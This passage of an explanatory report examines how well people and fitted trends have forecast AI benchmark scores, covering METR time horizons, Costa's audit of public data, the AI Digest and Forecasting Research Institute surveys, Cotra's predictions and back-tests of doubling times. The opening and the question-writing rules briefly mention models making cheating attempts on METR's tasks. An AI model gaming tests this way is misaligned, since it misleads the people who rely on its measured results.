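The second interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Planned Obsolescence forecast a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026. If this test had settled that question, the outcome would have been below the range by the standard method and above it by either of the other two.

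METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That approach may be reasonable for judging whether a model is dangerous, but it would not work for settling a forecast. Many forecasts are about whether the trend will continue, and a result that assumes the trend can't be used to check them.

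A question could instead refer to METR's public tracker, where METR publishes only estimates it is confident in. In August the tracker had no value for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also leaves out some of the best models. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has limited capacity. Anyone forecasting the highest value on the tracker is therefore also forecasting which models METR will manage to test.

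The November update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the test again, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that one task required models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both are second-hand press accounts, and "about a week" is too imprecise to settle a numerical question.

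Longer tasks raise the highest time horizon a test can measure, but timing people on them is expensive, and errors in the human times directly affect the result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 24 hours could really be as short as 10 hours or as long as 55.

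Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This suggests a question about how fast horizons are growing would be safer than one about their level. But the growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous blogger who had AI write nearly all the code, so someone else should check the figures.

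### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that the data couldn't support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit uses evidence up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections.

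A common forecasting method relates a model's abilities to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. This method requires systems with public figures for both. In the audit, 27 systems are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model itself private, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

| Public data available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
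| Estimate of training compute | 8 of 27 | 35 of 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 of 27 | 0 of 35 |
| Both | 7 of 27 | 0 of 35 |

Only seven systems have both, and all seven date from before 2026, because no closed system from 2026 in the audit has a compute estimate. Costa argues that analysts can't treat these gaps as random, since they depend on what developers choose to disclose and when. The gaps are a serious problem for forecasts based on compute, but they matter much less for forecasts that extend the trend in past scores.

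The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) come from one source, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Costa measures this concentration by squaring each source's share and adding up the squares, which gives 0.542. Dividing one by that number gives 1.85, so the record is about as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally large sources, although it has 16. An error in how METR times people or scores tasks could affect all 52 results at once.

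However, the 73.2% probably overstates METR's dominance. METR reads a system's 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve, and 26 systems with both horizons would account for exactly METR's 52 results. Counting each curve once would leave 26 results out of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the original forecasting project, which may have favoured models that METR had tested.

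The audit's most useful finding for question writers concerns METR's change of tasks in January. Seven systems have horizons on both the old set, 1.0, and the new one, 1.1. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values:

$$\log_2 H_{1.1} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 H_{1.0}$$

Here $H$ is a system's 50% horizon on each set of tasks. If the slope $\beta$ were 1, moving to the new tasks would multiply every horizon by the same factor. Growth rates would then stay the same, and anyone could convert an old forecast with that factor. The estimated slope is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new tasks appear to multiply longer horizons by a larger factor than shorter ones.

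If one model's horizon is twice as long as another's on the old tasks, it is about 2.3 times as long ($2^{1.206}$) on the new ones. A tenfold difference becomes sixteenfold. If a forecast of fourfold growth in the best horizon over a year were exactly right on the old tasks, it would look too cautious on the new ones, where growth would be about 5.3-fold.

The uneven rise in difficulty that Fithian found may be one reason for such stretching. For AI systems, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks, but METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily across all task lengths, so the horizon it gives could depend on the mix of task lengths in the set.

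The fit uses only seven systems, though. The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system is left out, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But at the bottom of the confidence interval, a doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponds to a 2.03-fold increase on the new ones, which is almost no stretching. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, despite their wide margins of error.

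METR (2026) cautions that growth on the two sets can't be compared directly over the whole period, because it didn't test the oldest models on the new tasks. When it reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. The stretching therefore seems to matter more for forecasts about recent models than for the long-run trend.

Whether a new test appears to stretch the scale can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with their logarithms. It was 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, close to the 1 that a simple shift would give. The log-odds scale suits scores that can't exceed 100%, but that alone doesn't make it the right one.

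The audit is a preprint by a single author, Costa, who chose the systems and decided how to classify the events. Costa provides the data and code, and names four systems known to be missing. The percentages describe only this selection, and developers may have much fuller records. The missing compute estimates and the small number of systems tested on both METR task sets are easier to verify than the broader claims about concentration.

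### Writing questions that can be settled

Costa recommends that anyone publishing a dated forecast state the exact benchmark version, model, harness, scoring method and computing budget, and say how independent the sources are. The cases above suggest more specific rules for question writers.

1. Save a copy of the tasks when the question opens. Decide then whether later corrections will count, and avoid tasks that depend on live web pages.
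2. Use the same tester and harness for the starting and final figures, and give the date of the starting figure. The revenue question in the 2025 survey used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, which was already out of date when the survey opened in November.
3. Require a result on every task, or say which subset will do.
4. Decide whether the question is about the best model in existence or the best one that a particular organisation has tested.
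5. Say how many attempts a model gets, and whether cheating counts as failure.
6. Name a second source in case the first one stops publishing.
7. Decide what happens if the result is above the range the test can measure.

Cancelling a question when models outgrow the test would remove the cases where progress was fastest, and so make cautious forecasters look more accurate than they were. With METR's 1.1 tasks, the question could instead resolve as "above 16 hours". The scorer could still use the CRPS by stopping the integral at 16 hours. Someone who put 90% of their probability above 16 hours would then score better than someone who put 90% below it, and nobody would have to decide whether the true value was 20 hours or 200.

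Here is the earlier RepairBench question rewritten along these lines:

> What will be the highest score on the 200 RepairBench tasks archived on 1 March 2026, among models that the publisher has tested by the end of 31 December 2026 (UTC)? The publisher must run all 200 tasks with the harness archived on the same date, allowing one attempt per task. Attempts it classes as cheating count as failures. Later corrections to the tasks do not count. If the publisher stops using these tasks, a named university laboratory will run them on the top three models on the publisher's new leaderboard. If the laboratory cannot do so by 31 January 2027, the organisers will cancel the question. The best score under these rules on 1 March is 46%.

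Faulty tasks remain a problem under this wording. If 30 of the 200 tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, no model can score more than 85% without cheating. Forecasters who suspect such faults should lower their forecasts accordingly, because they are predicting the score itself, which faulty tests limit however good the models are at fixing programs.

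## How accurate have people been about test scores months ahead?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasters from the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The two most notable benchmarks, according to Bounded Regret's *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and the knowledge test MMLU. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system.

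Their forecasts for MATH were far too low. The best score after one year was 50.3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, quotes Steinhardt as saying that results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The Hypermind forecasters made the largest errors, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

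Hypermind's software may have made the forecasters look slightly less accurate than they were. One forecaster, commenting on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, wrote that the interface sometimes limited how wide a forecast could be. They saw a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside their 90% interval because of this limit, but thought the MATH result would very probably have been above their 95th percentile even without it.

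A September 2025 paper by the Forecasting Research Institute also found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test). The institute cites this paper in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

A 2023 review by Metaculus of its own AI questions was more favourable. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.207, 17% better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. On 88 numerical questions, with every range rescaled to 0–1, its average CRPS was 0.096, 44% better than the 0.172 from spreading probability evenly over the range. Metaculus told critics who had called the yes-or-no forecasts close to chance that many of the questions were close calls, so even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time in its simulations.

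But the review is only weak evidence of how well people predict test scores months ahead. Its questions also covered funding, laws, hardware and company strategy. Metaculus averaged each score over the whole time a question was open, so forecasts made shortly before the answer came out counted too. Anyone who knows the current figure can also easily beat an even spread.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

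The survey by Binksmith and colleagues is a better test, because everyone answered 11 to 13 months before the deadline and the organisers scored all the benchmark questions afterwards. AI Digest (2025) promoted the survey through its Twitter account, mailing list and staff's networks. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have led some of their followers to take part.

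The 421 respondents were therefore mostly people who already followed AI closely. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. We can't assume their accuracy is typical of AI researchers, let alone of the public.

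All questions were optional. Between 345 and 380 people answered each of the five benchmark questions, and fewer than half of them added a valid 80% interval.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
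| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The median forecaster expected about three-quarters of the actual rise on OSWorld and slightly more than half on Cybench, but overestimated the rise on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, measured from a baseline of 55%. Only the Cybench median was off by 20 points or more.

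The intervals also did well overall, with 557 of the 684 valid ones (81%) containing the result across the five benchmarks. But there were only five outcomes, and Epoch notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together. If one model had turned out much better or worse than expected, coverage could have dropped on all five. The coverage for OSWorld may also be too high, because Epoch seems to have calculated it before revising the result upwards.

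The respondents did less well outside the laboratory: they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

Epoch identified two likely reasons for the Cybench miss from the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, arguing instead that the puzzles seemed hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a good result on a hacking test might attract unwelcome scrutiny. But Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5.

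The wrong starting figure probably also contributed to the error. Respondents were told 35%, and their median forecast was 27 points higher. Adding 27 points to the correct figure of 45% would have given 72%, halving the error.

The result is slightly uncertain. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and its model solved 32, so the score on all 40 would have been either 80% or 82.5%.

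Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but their reasons were plausible. They argued that software problems suit "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that AI companies tune their models for this benchmark. Some added that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch's reviewer thought these arguments were all broadly right and was puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. The faulty tests that OpenAI later found are one possible explanation.

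Some respondents forecast average RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch estimates is the maximum possible. Epoch suspects they never considered this limit, although the survey included the figures needed to calculate it.

### What the o3 announcement did to the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. By then, about a third of the people on the leaderboard had answered. The later forecasts were generally higher, most of all on FrontierMath, where o3's reported 24% was already above the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

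According to Epoch, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points below the final result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterward. This implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median of 40% was nearly perfect only because the two groups missed in opposite directions. If the survey had closed just before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been one of the worst in the table.

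The later group had overreacted to a single result, and Epoch's reviewer made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considered even 75% reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks those levels were a poor guide to how hard the problems would be for AI systems, partly because a system can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

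A better starting figure might have helped here too, since OpenAI's 24% was higher than Epoch's own result for o3.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has more established experts than the AI Digest survey. At launch, it included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts' field made little difference to their forecasts. When the institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on each question, it found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

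Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The publisher regularly replaces the problems, but the institute says the 2026 question will resolve to at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets.

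The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. The median forecast was about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

With so few problems, luck has a large effect on the score. If the 15 were a random sample of similar problems, solving five would be consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The answer is also the best score on any set, so a lucky result can raise it but an unlucky one can't lower it. Forecasters should therefore have predicted a score higher than the success rate they expected of a typical model.

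In a later survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which set a new record with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, the public's median forecast was already too low, and the experts' was only 18 minutes above the record.

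The horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December. That is close to METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, so the median expert seems to have expected growth at roughly the historical rate. The April figure was a poor starting point for the forecast, because METR was about to publish a result for a much better model. The question stays open until the end of the year, and the answer could still be close to the experts' forecast if METR publishes no higher figure.

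### Individual records

Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, finished third in the AI Digest survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. Like the other early respondents, she greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, but she overestimated it on almost every other benchmark.

Three members of the AI Futures Project also did well. The project reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th and Thomas Larsen 16th, both ahead of Daniel Kokotajlo. Their high forecasts helped all three gain on most other respondents on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo on RE-Bench, because they forecast too much progress. One year's ranking on a handful of related questions also depends a good deal on luck.

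In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed how her ten predictions about practical tasks for 2026 stood on 13 August. Two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, did much of the checking. The percentages in the table are the chances she had given that AI systems would manage each task by the end of the year.

| Type of task | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
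|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not done, but close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
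| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a game as good as a named, well-regarded one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The olympiad prediction was easy to judge because several AI systems earned full marks in July. Other predictions required more judgement. Fable thought an AI system had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view before settling on "unclear". AI systems had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematics questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write a paper unaided. Cotra considered the prediction about a mathematics paper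 "beaten in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

The wording of one prediction also changed. In January the opponent at Slay the Spire 2 was "a top player", but in the August review it was a top player with 50 hours of practice. The systems fell well short of both standards, so the change didn't affect the verdict, but it could have in a closer case.

Cotra concludes that AI systems are reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

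A much longer record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the following year. State of AI Report (2026) lists the review's own grades for 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

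Nobody can calculate a Brier score from these figures, because the predictions have no probabilities. According to the report, many of the predicted events were unlikely, in which case 48% might be impressive, but readers can't check how unlikely the forecasters thought they were. Most of the predictions are also about companies, governments or investment rather than test scores. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, those about research scored 63% with half credit, and those about investment scored 38%.

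The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the report's own past predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 the report predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best model at the time scored 90.88% with 2.44 billion parameters. The report counts this prediction as a hit because a model scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many. That model met neither condition, so under the report's own definition the prediction should have been a partial hit at best. The report publishes a reason for each grade, which makes such errors easy to find.

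### The bias in scoring before the deadline

If someone predicts that an event will happen by December, a scorer can mark the prediction right as soon as the event happens, but can't mark it wrong until the deadline has passed. A review before the deadline therefore includes plenty of events that came sooner than expected and no failed predictions.

By August, AI systems had reached four of Cotra's ten milestones, if the probable and ambiguous cases count as done. She had given three of them an 80% chance and the other a 20% chance. Someone who looked only at the settled predictions would find that every event had happened, and might conclude that she had been much too cautious.

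If the systems reach no more milestones by December, they will have completed three of the five tasks she gave an 80% chance, one fewer than she expected, and one of the five she gave a 20% chance, as she expected. If they also manage the short video, which she thinks they are on track to do, they will have completed four of the five 80% tasks. Her forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated, even though they looked too cautious in August.

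Treating everything still open as a failure creates the opposite bias, because some of those events will happen later. A fairer approach is to compare the number of events so far with the number that should have happened by now. If an event is equally likely to arrive on any day until it happens, its chance of having arrived is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^f$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability for the whole period and $f$ is the fraction of the period that has passed. Cotra made her predictions in mid-January, so by 13 August about 60% of the period had gone. An 80% forecast then implies a 62% chance that the event has already happened, and a 20% forecast implies 13%. For five tasks of each kind, the expected total is

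$$5 \times 0.62 + 5 \times 0.13 \approx 3.7$$

The actual total was four on a generous count, or two counting only the clear cases. Assuming a constant rate, the milestones were arriving at about the predicted pace or more slowly. But the rate may not be constant. If AI systems improve over time, more milestones should arrive late in the year, and four by August would be ahead of schedule. Cotra may be right about faster progress, but ten milestones are too few to confirm it.

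The same bias affects questions about the best score on a test, because a record can only rise. A year-end forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in January, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. The Forecasting Research Institute could report within weeks that its experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro had been too low, but it would have had to wait about a year to report that they were too high. The median forecast was still wrong, and later results can't change that. But early reports from a set of questions that are still open will make forecasters as a group look more cautious than they are.

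Early grading can also be unfair to a single forecast. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some US elections in 2026, and graded this a partial hit before the November elections. The prediction could still come true in full.

### The questions still open for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It asked about benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Its benchmark questions are unresolved, so of the two surveys, only the 2025 one has complete results.

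Cotra's numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 are also open. She expected the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 in January to 169, almost exactly matching the recent trend of 15.5 points a year. She expected a best score of about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, slightly below the 85% or so implied by her index forecast, because progress usually slows as scores approach the maximum. By early March she had decided that her time-horizon forecast of 24 hours was too low, but it may be hard to score because METR has difficulty measuring such long horizons.

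## How well do fitted trends predict test scores?

Some of the forecasts above did little more than extend past trends. Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index almost matched its recent growth, and the expert panel's median for the 80% time horizon implied roughly METR's long-run doubling time. The accuracy of such forecasts depends on how well the trends predict later results, which can now be checked for several of them.

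### From a trend to a score

To turn a trend into a forecast, an analyst chooses a measure of general capability, fits a line to its past growth, extends the line to the date in the question, and converts the projected value into a benchmark score. Analysts usually fit the line only to record-setting models, because most questions are about the best score.

The conversion is necessary because benchmark scores don't rise in a straight line. While a test is far too hard, even improving models score close to zero. Scores then climb quickly and level off near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with an S-curve:

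$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Researchers can observe only the scores, so they must estimate everything on the right-hand side. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Only the gap between capability and difficulty affects a score, so the scale has no natural zero. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test. The fit used no information about release dates, yet the capabilities of record-setting models rose in roughly a straight line,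 by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and a more readable scale. Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If those scores correspond to 130 and 150 on the index, one unit on their scale is about 24 index points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is then about 13 points a year, close to Epoch's later figure of 14.

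For RepairBench, the invented benchmark from earlier, the best score in March was 46%. Suppose its slope is 0.1 per index point. At 14 points a year, ten months add 11.7 points of capability, and the forecast for December is

$$\sigma\big(\ln(0.46/0.54) + 0.1 \times 11.7\big) = \sigma(1.01) \approx 73\%$$

With a slope of 0.05 the forecast would be 60%, and with 0.2 it would be 90%. Changing the growth rate makes less difference: 10 points a year would give 66%, and 18 would give 79%. The slope is hardest to estimate when a benchmark is new and most models score near zero on it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts for those benchmarks too low.

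A single capability index also can't capture every model's strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability implied, while several Claude models scored lower than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. A forecaster could therefore predict the index correctly but still be wrong about a particular test, especially one that developers are training their models to pass.

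### Tests against later scores

A curve that fits past scores well may still predict future scores badly. Researchers check for this with a *back-test*, in which they fit the curve to only the earlier results and compare its predictions with the later ones.

David Owen's 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Owen found that compute could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

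Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Two methods predicted scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general capability, then used it to predict scores. This measure was either a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, or a common factor extracted from scores on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points.

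| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor in benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on date were more accurate than forecasts based on compute whenever the method included an intermediate step. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, and few models set records in them, so the forecast errors are a poor guide to how accurate the methods would be a year ahead.

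In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026. They used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, the second-best combination, because ratings were public for nearly all leading models. They forecast the scores that the best harnesses would achieve on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and gave lower forecasts of 54% and 55% for their own plain harness. Scores from other harnesses can't show whether the lower forecasts were right. The forecasts for the best harnesses can be compared with the median forecasts and results from the AI Digest survey, which had closed a few weeks before the paper was published.

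| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend was slightly closer than the median person on the first two outcomes and much further away on the third. Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Three outcomes are too few to show which approach is better, but they suggest that people and trends can err in the same direction. The trend for SWE-bench Verified was fitted on the assumption that scores could reach 100%, although faulty tests may have kept them lower. Even so, it missed by 6 points, whereas a forecast of no change from 62.2%, the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have missed by almost 19.

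The RE-Bench forecast had a weaker basis. It relied on METR's scores for eight models, and METR had put little effort into getting the best performance out of them, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecast might be too conservative. They expected models to reach a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year early, which was inside the interval, but the interval spanned nearly eight years, so a miss was unlikely.

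They also warned that their trends came mostly from models that improved through larger training runs, before developers began training models to reason at length. Ho and colleagues found that this change had affected their own measure. They fitted a line to data up to September 2024, a cutoff they chose because it was close to the worst moment for a forecast. The line slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

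The best fit to the full data puts a change of pace in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who kept using the old slope would have been about eight index points too low after one year. However, the date and size of the change are uncertain, and the detection method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

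Other trends have missed by much more. One group used data up to April 2026 to project the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's new model was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model could do nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

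### One projection with three doubling times

If a time horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, its value after $t$ days is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

METR's January 2026 table lists a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about nine months (273 days) later. METR has published several doubling times, and they give very different forecasts of Opus 4.5's horizon.

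| Doubling time | Period it describes | When METR estimated it | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | March 2025 | 150 minutes |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | January 2026 | 255 minutes |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2026 | 510 minutes |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729.

Only the first row tests a forecast made in advance. METR had reported a doubling time of about seven months by March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR calculated the other two rates afterwards, from data that included Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast based on a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of 2.1. At that pace, horizons would have reached 320 minutes about seven and a half months later than they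 did.

Even the first row's forecast uses a little hindsight, because its starting value of 60 minutes comes from METR's newer set of tasks. On the old set, the starting value was 56 minutes, the forecast was 140 minutes and the result was 289 minutes. The forecast misses by about the same factor but now falls within the result's confidence interval, which was wide (110 to 1,268 minutes) because the old set had few long tasks.

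According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, METR's original report mentioned a possible faster doubling time of three to five months in 2024, based on six data points. Over 273 days, that range gives a time horizon of about 210 to 480 minutes, which includes the measured value. A forecast using that range would have been better, though less precise.

This pair of models also can't show which of the faster rates is right. The horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 113 days. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes, the doubling time could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days, even assuming the starting value is exact.

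The next record came from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the 207-day rate predicts about 7 hours and the 89-day rate about 10. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but Lee points out that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range includes both predictions, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

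Other tests suggest a doubling time of four to five months in recent years. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found about five months on a different benchmark between June 2023 and February 2026, using a language model's estimates of how long people would take. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon implies about four months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling every 130 days. These estimates aren't independent, since many of the same models appear in all of them. METR's 131 days also partly reflects its change of tasks, since the old set gave 165 days for the same period.

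The choice of rate matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's open question about the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026, for which the experts' median was 3.4 hours. Starting from the April record of 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach 3.7 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 196 days, 5.8 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and about 11 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR had published all three rates before the survey opened, so this time the result will be a fair test of them, though they describe the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon may grow at a different pace.

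### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

All these projections assume that growth continues at a steady rate. But the early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so capability could eventually level off, just as scores on a single benchmark do. METR considered this possibility in its original study and found that any slowdown would be far in the future.

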